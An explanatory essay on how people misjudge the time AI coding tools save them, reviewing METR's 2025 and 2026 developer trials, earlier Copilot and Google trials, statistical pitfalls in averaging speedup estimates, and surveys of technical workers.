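If people underestimate the time without AI by as much as software companies underestimate their projects, a job they say would have taken 10 hours would really have taken 13 or 14. If it took 5 hours with AI, they would report a speedup of 2× when the true speedup was 2.6× to 2.8×. This error is most plausible for a large job of a familiar kind, when the worker imagines it going smoothly and has timed the AI-assisted work. If workers guess both times from memory and underestimate both by the same proportion, the errors cancel and the reported speedup is right.

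Yet the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The older research did not involve AI, so it can't show why they made this mistake, but several explanations are plausible.

People expect AI to help, and this can affect their estimates of how long work would have taken without it. Someone who remembers that a job took two hours with AI, and believes that AI usually halves the time, may conclude from that belief alone that it would have taken four. What people want to be true can also affect their estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which participants who could win money for folding paper quickly predicted shorter times than the others, but took about as long. A manager who persuaded the company to buy an AI tool has a similar reason to believe that the work would have been slow without it.

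People may also mistake effort for time. Two hours of writing code by hand takes constant concentration, while two hours with an agent might include an hour of watching it work. If the worker remembers only the tiring hour, the agent will seem to have halved the time, even though the job took two hours either way.

People easily forget time spent checking and fixing an agent's work because some of it comes later. Suppose a job would take three hours by hand. With an agent it takes one hour, plus half an hour of review and another half hour the following week to fix a bug. A worker who remembers only the first hour will report a speedup of 3× instead of the real 1.5×. A perfect estimate of the time without AI would not correct this, because the error is in the time with AI.

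The time a task would take without AI is ambiguous when workers have lost practice. A developer who has relied on an agent for a year might need six hours for a job that used to take four. Six hours is a fair estimate for today, but it includes two hours due to lost skill, so it overstates the tool's advantage over the developer's earlier speed.

Lack of practice may also affect the estimate itself. In the experiments with paper rabbits and piano pieces, people underestimated tasks they knew well and overestimated unfamiliar ones. As developers get used to working with AI, working without it becomes less familiar, so they may stop underestimating how long it takes and start overestimating it. People who use AI for jobs they have never done by hand may already overestimate how long those jobs would take without it.

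### What averaging can correct

Researchers often average many estimates, hoping the errors will cancel. With speedups, the errors don't fully cancel in an ordinary average. If the true speedup is 2×, and one person says 4× while another says 1×, each is wrong by a factor of 2, but their average is 2.5×.

To see how large this effect can be, assume that the errors are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. An estimate is then as likely to be twice the true value or more as it is to be half of it or less, and the median estimate is correct. Suppose also that estimates are typically off by a factor of 2, in the sense that about two-thirds of them fall between half and twice the true value. If *σ* is the natural logarithm of that typical factor, the arithmetic mean will be too high by a factor of

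e^(*σ*²/2)

For a factor of 2, *σ* is about 0.69 and the mean is 1.27 times too high. For a factor of 3, *σ* is about 1.10 and the mean is 1.83 times too high. A true speedup of 2× would therefore appear as about 2.5× or 3.7×, and asking more people would not correct the error.

The median and the geometric mean avoid this problem. To get the geometric mean of *n* estimates, we multiply them and take the *n*th root, so an estimate that is double the true value cancels one that is half of it. In the example with two people, the geometric mean of 4 and 1 is 2, which is correct. The median depends only on the middle estimate, so it doesn't matter how extreme the highest ones are. With twenty independent estimates that are typically off by a factor of 2, the geometric mean will typically be within about 17% of the truth.

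Neither figure gives the total hours saved, which depend heavily on a few large jobs. In an IT project described by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, workers overestimated 215 tasks and underestimated 196, yet the tasks together took 15% longer than estimated. A job can take five times longer than planned but can't take less than zero time, so the large underestimates outweighed the more numerous overestimates. This effect makes estimated totals too low, whereas random errors in the estimates make average speedups too high. Without timing some of the work, we can't know which effect is larger for AI.

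Picking the most impressive result causes a larger error than using the wrong average. Suppose a company collects estimates for twenty tasks that all have the same true speedup, and the errors are again typically a factor of 2. The largest estimate will typically be about 3.5 times too high. For a tool that doubles people's speed, the largest estimate would be about 7×, and for a tool that saves no time, it would be about 3.5×. If the errors are typically a factor of 3, the largest estimate will typically be about 7.4 times too high. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen discuss a general version of this problem, the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best among many uncertain ones usually turns out worse than expected. The company could avoid this problem by publishing all twenty estimates and their median.

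Averaging estimates does not remove an error that everyone shares. If everyone overestimates the time without AI by 50%, the median and the geometric mean are also 50% too high, and collecting more estimates only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Shared errors are likely when everyone answers the same questionnaire with the same anchor, or has heard the same claims about how much AI helps. Detecting them requires timing comparable work with and without AI.

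## The 2025 trial that measured developers' beliefs and their actual times

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without, and estimated how much time AI had saved them. They took longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster.

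### How the trial worked

The developers all contributed regularly to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Most had more than a decade of experience, and they had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about ten years in age and 1.1 million lines of code. One was scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library.

Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and where possible split large jobs into pieces of two hours or less. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. After the developer made both forecasts, METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for that task.

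The developers defined the tasks in advance, which avoided a problem with studies that count lines of code or completed changes. In those studies, AI can seem to help when developers merely write longer code or split the same work into more pieces.

Developers could use any AI tools they liked on 136 tasks, but no generative AI on the other 110. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available. METR gave them subscriptions and basic training, and paid them $150 an hour whether or not AI was allowed. Because developers could choose not to use AI even when METR allowed it, the trial measured the effect of having AI available. In the screen recordings METR analyzed, developers didn't use AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

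The developers recorded their own working time, including any changes they made after another programmer reviewed the result, but not the wait for the review. The reported times therefore include some of the later repairs that people tend to forget. The developers also recorded their screens, which let METR check the reported times. For tasks with recordings, AI increased the time by 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' own figures.

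The tasks differed in difficulty, so METR estimated the effect of AI with a regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β* · AI + *δ* · log *F* + *ε*

*T* is the time a task took, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which serves as a measure of the task's difficulty, and *ε* is the remaining variation. For tasks with the same forecast, e^*β* is the typical ratio of the time with AI allowed to the time without it. METR estimated *β* at about 0.17, so e^*β* is about 1.19, meaning tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer.

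Adjusting for difficulty made a large difference to the measured slowdown. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were somewhat harder. Developers forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Comparing average times without the adjustment gives a slowdown of 34%.

### What people believed and what METR measured

METR asked the developers again at the end of the trial how AI had affected their time. It also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. METR gave the experts a detailed description of the trial, including how much experience the developers had with AI tools, and offered them money for accurate predictions.

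| Source | Effect of AI on time | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | 39% less | 1.64× |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 38% less | 1.61× |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32× |
| Developers' belief afterward | 20% less | 1.25× |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84× |

The perception gap is the difference between the last two rows. The developers overstated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 divided by 0.84). For a task that took an hour with AI, they would typically have estimated 75 minutes without it, whereas the measured effect implies about 50 minutes. The ends of METR's confidence interval give a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, but this range ignores uncertainty about the developers' average belief.

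The developers' estimate of the time saved fell only from 24% to 20% over the trial, even though each of them worked for about 30 hours on average. The outside experts were even further off, so knowing more about AI or economics didn't help.

The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. The slowdown was also smaller on tasks where they expected AI to save more time, and it disappeared where they expected to save at least a third. Developers' judgment could therefore be useful for deciding which tasks to give to AI, even though they were wrong about whether AI saved time overall.

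### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other ten. They warn that this part of the analysis is speculative, because splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves too little data for firm conclusions.

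One of the five is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and they had often spent time reviewing and testing the ones they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all of its code and starting again by hand. 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted.

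The developers also knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add. They slowed down more on kinds of tasks they had often done. On unfamiliar work, some found AI very helpful. A developer using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

Two other explanations concern the projects. Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complicated codebases, where it sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file. It also lacked context that nobody had written down, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older versions.

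The remaining explanation is the developers' optimism. They were free to work without AI, so anyone who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped using it. They apparently didn't notice, so they kept using it on tasks they could have finished faster by hand.

The recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent that time instead on writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results, and they were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%, so neither would explain the whole slowdown on its own.

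Becker and colleagues found little support for several mundane explanations. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor probably didn't cause the slowdown. Those who finished all their assigned tasks were 21% slower, so the result is unlikely to come from people abandoning hard tasks when they couldn't use AI.

### Why the developers may not have noticed

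Most of these explanations concern the slowdown itself and don't explain why the developers failed to notice it. A developer who loses an hour to bad AI code could remember losing it. The trial provides less evidence about why the developers misjudged their time, but working with AI may have felt easier. One developer said it "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued something about it other than speed.

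One participant, the maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, later described the experience. With AI, a performance problem estimated at 30 minutes took more than four hours, as did a set of tests estimated at one hour. The AI ignored the project's conventions and got stuck on simple errors. But trying to get it to write repetitive tests without help felt like a game, and the maintainer found this more engaging than typing similar code over and over. In retrospect, the maintainer wasn't surprised that AI had felt faster while slowing the work down.

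The same maintainer also overestimated the time some tasks took without AI and underestimated it for others, so the two bad examples are weak evidence about the size of the slowdown. They do show that a person can enjoy the work, remember many of the problems and still misjudge how long it took.

### Objections to the slowdown

The slowdown is statistically fragile because the trial had only 16 developers. Lijo reanalyzed METR's data with a method better suited to small samples and got an interval from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, which barely includes zero. Becker and colleagues also tried several other methods, which gave intervals similar to or somewhat wider than that of their main analysis. Lijo calculates that a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% slowdown would take about 1,350 tasks.

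AI's effect may also have varied widely around the average. Three-quarters of the developers were estimated to be slower with AI, but these individual estimates are very uncertain. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data can't show how often AI helped. Lijo finds that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

Willison suspected that the developers were slow because they were still learning to use the tools. More than half had never used Cursor before, and the one developer in the original analysis with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI. But after the paper appeared, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported having had over 100 hours of experience all along. Including both reduces the apparent speedup among experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to confirm or refute Willison's theory.

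Nate Rush, one of the lead authors, answered this objection on Hacker News, under the name narush, by pointing out that some earlier trials had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools. Most participants in METR's trial had also used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, and Cursor closely resembles an editor that most of them knew. The paper found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor. Rush accepts that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial could not test.

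Much more practice with AI would create a different problem, because developers would lose skill at working by hand, which also inflates the speedup. Rush admits it is hard to say how much experience the comparison group should have.

The choice of projects limits where the result applies. Experts working on code they have known for years have less to gain from AI than someone starting a new project or working in an unfamiliar one. The tasks were also shorter than the developers' usual work. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups in other settings, and they don't claim that AI slows down most developers.

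Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, which could have biased the results. If they did the tasks without AI first, while they were fresh, the tasks with AI would have taken longer for reasons unrelated to AI. Becker and colleagues found no sign of this but could not rule it out. Unlike a lack of practice, this could also exaggerate the perception gap, because the developers might have been right about AI and METR's measurement wrong. But task order could explain the entire gap only if it made the tasks with AI take about 50% longer, which seems a lot for two-hour tasks.

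The 19% slowdown is poor evidence of what AI tools do for programmers at the end of 2026, because the developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, with models that companies have since replaced several times. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models might soon speed up the same people on the same projects. METR concluded from a late-2025 follow-up that this had probably happened, although developers' reluctance to work without AI distorted the results.

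### Whether the belief and the measurement describe the same thing

The perception gap compares a regression on 246 task times with 16 answers to an exit survey question. Developers estimated how much AI had changed the time it took to complete the issues in the experiment, where 2 meant AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 meant half as fast. METR converted these answers into ratios of times and averaged them, giving more weight to developers who had completed more tasks.

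Developers may have thought only of the tasks on which they used AI, while METR's measurement also includes those on which they could have used it but didn't. If they used AI on 84% of the tasks where it was allowed, and it saved 20% of the time on those, the average saving would be about 17%, which is still far from the measured 19% increase in time. The choice of average doesn't explain the gap either, because the other reasonable ways to average the measured times give an even larger slowdown.

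A more serious possibility is that the developers compared their time with AI to the time they would have needed to produce the same result by hand. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. If all of the extra code was useful and would have taken proportionately longer to write by hand, producing the same result by hand would have taken 1.47 times as long as doing the original task by hand, compared with 1.19 times with AI. That is a speedup of about 1.24×, which is almost exactly what the developers believed.

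The assumption is probably too generous. The 47% increase is not statistically significant, and AI often writes more lines to do the same thing. In its survey, METR also asked about the time needed to complete the issues, not the time needed for everything the developers ended up writing. Some said AI had led them to make extra improvements, while others said it hadn't changed what they built. Extra work might therefore account for part of the gap, but the trial didn't measure how much of the additional code was useful.

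The developers gave a single ratio in the survey, so their answers also can't show whether they misjudged the time with AI or the time without it.

### Why METR trusted the perception gap more

In a later note on how it presented the trial, METR wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust conclusion than the slowdown. Its researchers considered titling the main graph "Developers Overestimate Speedup". One end of their confidence interval for the slowdown was close to zero, but the whole interval was far from what developers and experts had predicted. They also expected the gap between predicted and actual speedup to appear in more settings than the slowdown.

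METR nevertheless put the slowdown in the title. Its researchers were confident they had measured a real effect, and saying only that developers had overestimated their speedup would have hidden it. They were also wary of letting their own views decide what to emphasize. METR had recently reported rapid growth in the length of tasks AI could complete, and the developers' slowdown was in some tension with that.

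The statistical argument for a gap between the developers' beliefs and their actual times is strong. Even if AI had no effect on their times, they would still have overstated their speedup by a factor of 1.25. Expecting other people to make the same mistake is a judgment with less support, since it is based on one group of 16 people using one generation of tools.

### Whether the gap carries over to other tools

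People don't always overestimate how much AI helps. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, developers completed a small standardized task in 56% less time but estimated their gain at about 35%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) presents this as an underestimate and suggests that AI can exceed expectations on simple, well-defined tasks. But the confidence interval for the measured saving ran from 21% to 89%, so the developers' estimate might have been about right.

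Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found that people greatly overestimated time savings on much simpler tasks. Their three preregistered studies, with 2,691 participants in total, used tasks that people could do without help in under five minutes, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. In one study, some participants predicted how long tasks would take with and without a chatbot, while others did the tasks either with or without one.

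| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Participants predicted a speedup of 2.3× and the actual speedup was about 1.1×, so they overstated it by a factor of about 2.1. They predicted the time without AI quite accurately, and almost all of the error was in the time with AI. They seem to have underestimated how long it takes to write a prompt and read the answer. If this is also true of longer work, a claim that combines a timed AI session with an estimate of the unassisted time would avoid most of the error. That is a big assumption, since estimating how long it takes to do a sum is much easier than estimating a week of engineering.

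Using AI did not correct these beliefs. In another of the studies, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI. Those who had used AI were then more likely to expect it to be faster on the next tasks, and they chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had not. This resembles METR's finding that developers were almost as optimistic after the trial as before. But Yu and colleagues mostly compared people's predictions with other people's results, whereas METR's developers were looking back on their own work.

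*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found a similar pattern across many studies. Gains were most consistent when researchers asked developers about their productivity, while objective measurements more often showed no effect or a negative one. According to the review, self-reports and objective measurements shouldn't be treated as interchangeable, because developers who say they are more productive may not mean that they finish faster. The studies also covered different people and tasks, so the pattern doesn't show how inaccurate any individual developer's belief was.

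Even if people still overestimate how much AI helps, the factor of 1.5 from METR's trial may not apply to today's tools. METR observed the error only where AI's true effect was small. The error might shrink once a tool saves enough time for the benefit to be obvious, or grow as developers give AI more tasks they have never done by hand.

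## Other randomized trials and the difficulty of keeping a group without AI

Three studies before METR's 2025 trial had also timed programmers with and without AI. All three found that AI helped, and most of their participants were willing to work without it, although one company stopped its experiment early because the group without AI wanted it too. When METR tried to repeat its trial in August 2025, reluctance to work without AI had become the main obstacle.

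### The coding trials of 2022 to 2024

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial run in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and randomly chose which of them could use Copilot. They timed each programmer from opening the assignment until the code passed twelve automatic tests, and paid faster programmers more, from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour. Those who completed the task took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell the tool.

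Participants in both groups guessed an average gain of 35%, although those without Copilot had only watched a one-minute video about it. People who completed the task with Copilot apparently learned little about how much time it saved.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot during their ordinary work. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, the pieces of work developers submit for review. Across 4,867 developers, those who took up Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

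In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same realistic task and had half of them switch off three AI features in their code editor (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for seniority and other differences between engineers, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, but the confidence interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more.

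| Trial | Participants | What it measured | Result with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | Time on one small exercise | 56% less time | 2.3× |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Pull requests per week | 26% more | 1.26×, if hours and task size stayed the same |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Time on one realistic task | 21% less time | 1.27× |
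| METR's 2025 trial | 16 open-source developers | Time on their own tasks | 19% more time | 0.84× |

### Why the trials disagree

The web server exercise suited AI well because the instructions contained everything a programmer needed to know and the tests showed when the work was finished. METR's developers had to fit their changes into large projects with unwritten rules, which they already knew far better than the AI did. Google's exercise was in between. Engineers had to edit ten unfamiliar files using the company's internal systems, and the gain was less than half that of the web server exercise.

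Paradis and colleagues think that difference probably comes more from the participants than from the tools, because freelancers vary more in experience than full-time Google engineers. But the people, the tools and the task all differed between the two trials, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Evidence about experience is mixed. Peng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both found signs that less experienced developers gained more. In the Google trial, senior engineers seemed to gain more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

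Counting completed pull requests avoids the artificial exercise but makes the result harder to interpret. If developers worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, completing 26% more would mean spending about 21% less time on each, which happens to match Google's estimate. But developers may have split their work into smaller pull requests, or spent longer coding if Copilot made it more pleasant. Results on quality were also inconsistent. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the work after developers adopted Copilot, while at Accenture the code failed to compile more often.

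More pull requests also don't necessarily lead to more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined records from 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. The study was not randomized, but it covers far more companies than any trial. Developers' coding productivity rose, but the companies' software output rose by less. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A trial that times only the person writing the code would not measure the reviewer's extra work.

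Trials like METR's, which use developers' own tasks, are closer to normal work than trials that use a set exercise. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) describes METR's result as difficult to generalize, partly because the tasks varied so much. The design also depends on developers submitting a fair sample of their work, including tasks they would hate to do without AI.

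Some studies disagree only because they define productivity differently. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, and a typical study used about five. Two studies can therefore both report a productivity gain without using any of the same measures.

### METR's second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second trial, which used newer tools. The data covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again randomized each task, but many developers now worked with agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out whole tasks.

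| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

The estimates suggest that AI had started to save time, but both intervals for the second trial include zero. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving is large, but only ten of the original sixteen developers returned, and they may not have been typical of the group.

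Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. METR had published that number but explained that the data were too compromised to be reliable. The posts also left out the new developers, who made up most of the sample and showed almost no gain.

METR thinks AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, based largely on conversations with participants. It considers its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

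### What was missing from the data

METR's main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without it, and more developers than before refused to take part. One participant from the first trial was torn between helping with the research and using AI. Those who refused probably expected the most from AI, so the trial lost some of the developers AI may have helped most.

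Among developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Randomization can't correct for this, because it makes the tasks with and without AI comparable only among those that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI shortens seven of them to 3.8 hours each and the other three to one hour each. The table shows the average result of a perfectly run trial if the developer withheld some of those three.

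| Tasks withheld | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time savings | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 29.6 | 26% | 1.35× |
| One | 36 | 28.6 | 21% | 1.26× |
| Two | 32 | 27.6 | 14% | 1.16× |
| Three | 28 | 26.6 | 5% | 1.05× |

With all three withheld, the trial would correctly measure a saving of 5% on the submitted tasks, while AI saved 26% across the developer's whole workload. A larger sample would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 26%.

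Large tasks matter even more. If the developer had submitted the seven ordinary tasks plus one that would take twenty hours by hand but took two hours with AI, the saving would rise from 5% to 40%. But the twenty hours is the developer's own estimate. METR ran the trials to avoid relying on such estimates, which can be wrong, but it would need them to work out how much speedup the trial missed.

Those judgments have some value, because the slowdown in the first trial was smaller on tasks where developers expected AI to help more. AI therefore probably saved more time on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones, though perhaps not as much as developers believed.

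Lower pay probably added to the reluctance. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, so the developer would have earned $1,000 instead of $3,000 for doing the twenty-hour task by hand. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut. But the pay and the tools changed together, so METR can't separate their effects using the trial alone, and the growing reluctance to work without AI is weaker evidence that the tools had improved.

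After METR assigned tasks, some developers were less likely to finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If developers mostly abandoned the hardest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it was.

Agents also made time harder to record. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finished. Logging the whole wait makes AI look slower than it was, while logging only the minutes spent writing prompts and checking results may leave out time lost switching between tasks and make AI look faster. The error may also vary from one developer to another.

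METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. The missing tasks and people do seem to make the estimates too low, but the errors in recorded time make the lower bound less certain, although METR judged them a less serious problem. METR also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been affected, which limits the bias. But that minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI, whose speedup forecasters most want to know.

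### Estimating the missing speedup

METR published the data, which allowed others to look for differences among developers and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall time saving of 6% across both groups of developers. It then compares tasks using forecasts that developers made before learning whether they could use AI. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where they expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on other tasks. In a separate calculation, the developer who seemed to benefit most saved about 25%.

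To account roughly for the missing data, the reanalysis then assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing, and that these resemble the ones that showed the largest savings in the trial. That raises the overall estimate of time saved to about 20%, or a speedup of 1.25×.

This calculation was designed to favor a large speedup. The one-hour cutoff was chosen after trying several ways of dividing the tasks because it produced a bigger difference, and the reanalysis gives no confidence intervals. A developer's apparent 25% saving may also be partly luck, since chance alone would put someone at the top of a group of 57.

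But the estimate could still be too low. It assumes that the missing tasks resemble tasks in the data, whereas the developer who avoided twenty-hour jobs described a saving of 90%. If many of the withheld tasks were like that, reweighting the submitted ones would not reveal it. The reanalysis shows that moderate selection could turn a saving of 6% into one of 20%, but it can't rule out a much larger effect.

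### Trials in schools and offices

Researchers can still keep a group without AI in some settings. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, randomly assigned access to AI among 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. The apprentices worked on tasks from their training and on others deliberately beyond it. On the latter, AI raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points. Gains tended to be larger on the tasks where apprentices without AI did worst.

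This result can't be expressed as a speedup, because an apprentice who can't do a task without AI has no unassisted time to compare with. The experiment instead measures how AI changes what people can do.

*Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) randomly assigned 128 employees of a multinational industrial organization to work with or without AI. They did three kinds of office task: finding knowledge, packaging it for others and creating something new. AI made people faster at all three. It improved the quality of what they packaged and created, but worsened the quality of the knowledge they found.

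The researchers chose the tasks in both experiments, so participants couldn't hold back the ones they most wanted to do with AI. The results may not carry over to experienced programmers who direct several agents on their own projects.

### Shorter trials and fixed tasks

METR's first proposed remedy is shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. People may accept a few days without AI even if they wouldn't give it up for half of their work over several months. The Google trial offers some support. It reserved time in engineers' calendars for a single task, and 46 of the 48 engineers told to switch off AI completed it. But those engineers gave up 2024 tools that mostly suggested or edited code, which is easier than giving up an agent that does the whole task.

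Short trials also limit the size of the tasks. A twenty-hour task takes half a working week without AI, so a one-week experiment could include only about two per person. It would also miss problems that appear later, such as code that is hard to maintain.

When researchers fix the task, developers no longer decide which tasks enter the experiment. This design has the same advantages as the early exercises and the same main weakness, that one task may suit AI unusually well or badly. It also removes the effect of developers' knowledge of their own projects, which METR thought was one factor contributing to the slowdown in its original study.

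Differences between people also become a larger problem, because nobody can usefully do the same task twice. At Google, the time engineers spent on the task ranged from about 4 minutes to four and a half hours. With 48 people in each group, this variation was large enough that the interval around the adjusted result included a slight slowdown. Halving the width of that interval would require about four times as many engineers, or nearly 400. In METR's trials, each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences between developers mattered less.

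### Randomizing people instead of tasks

METR also considered assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, since they would know in advance whether they could use AI. But those assigned to work without AI would have to give it up entirely, so METR expects more of them to refuse or drop out. This design would also need more participants to detect the same effect.

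The experiments that Cui and colleagues combined included thousands of developers, yet the overall estimate was compatible with anything from a small gain to a large one. Output varied greatly from week to week, and developers submitted no pull requests in many weeks. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 led many more to sign up, but by April the control group was asking for access, and Microsoft ended the experiment early.

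The developers without Copilot in that experiment could at first keep working as they always had. A similar group today would have to give up tools that many of them use every day. They might also be out of practice at working without AI, which would inflate the measured speedup. Letting them practice for several weeks could reduce this problem but would make volunteers even harder to find.

### Comparing one model with another

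METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which no one had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8×.

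Everyone works on the same script, and a faster script is a better result, so METR can compare how long each group takes to reach the same standard. This removes much of the uncertainty about quality that complicates trials in which developers work on their own tasks. People may also be more willing to accept an older model than no model, which should make it easier to recruit heavy AI users.

However, the 1.8× is the speedup from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, so it can't be compared directly with METR's earlier results or with an expert's estimate of the time without AI. If another trial found that Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand on this task, the two results together would imply that Fable 5 gives a 2.7× speedup over working by hand. But METR would still need people to work by hand to measure the 1.5×, and both factors might differ for other kinds of tasks.

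## Surveys of researchers and engineers who use AI

People who refuse to work without AI may still answer questions about it, and a survey costs far less than a trial. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed technical workers about their use of AI and analyzed 349 responses. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3×. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4× to 2×, depending on the question.

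### METR's questions about speed and value

The speed question concerned how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. For value, METR told respondents to count whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and asked about it in three ways:

- How many months would it have taken, without AI, "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month"?
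- If the team had to replace the respondent with people who had the same skills and knowledge but no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire"?
- What fraction of the value of their work would the respondent have produced without AI?

Someone whose work AI has made twice as valuable should answer two months, at least two copies, and one half. The number of copies could be higher because several people have to coordinate, but those answers weren't clearly higher than the answers about months. The answers about months and fractions also differed noticeably, although METR had designed those questions to give the same result. Depending on the wording, the median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by 40% to 100%.

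METR expected the speed gain to exceed the value gain, because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise be worth their time. It was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Suppose an academic uses AI for four hours of a 40-hour week to build a website, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI speeds up nothing else, the speed gain for the week is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9×, while the website may add almost no value. The gap might be modest because few respondents do much of this kind of work, or because they didn't distinguish speed from value. METR has the impression that people commonly think in terms of speed, which would make their value answers too high.

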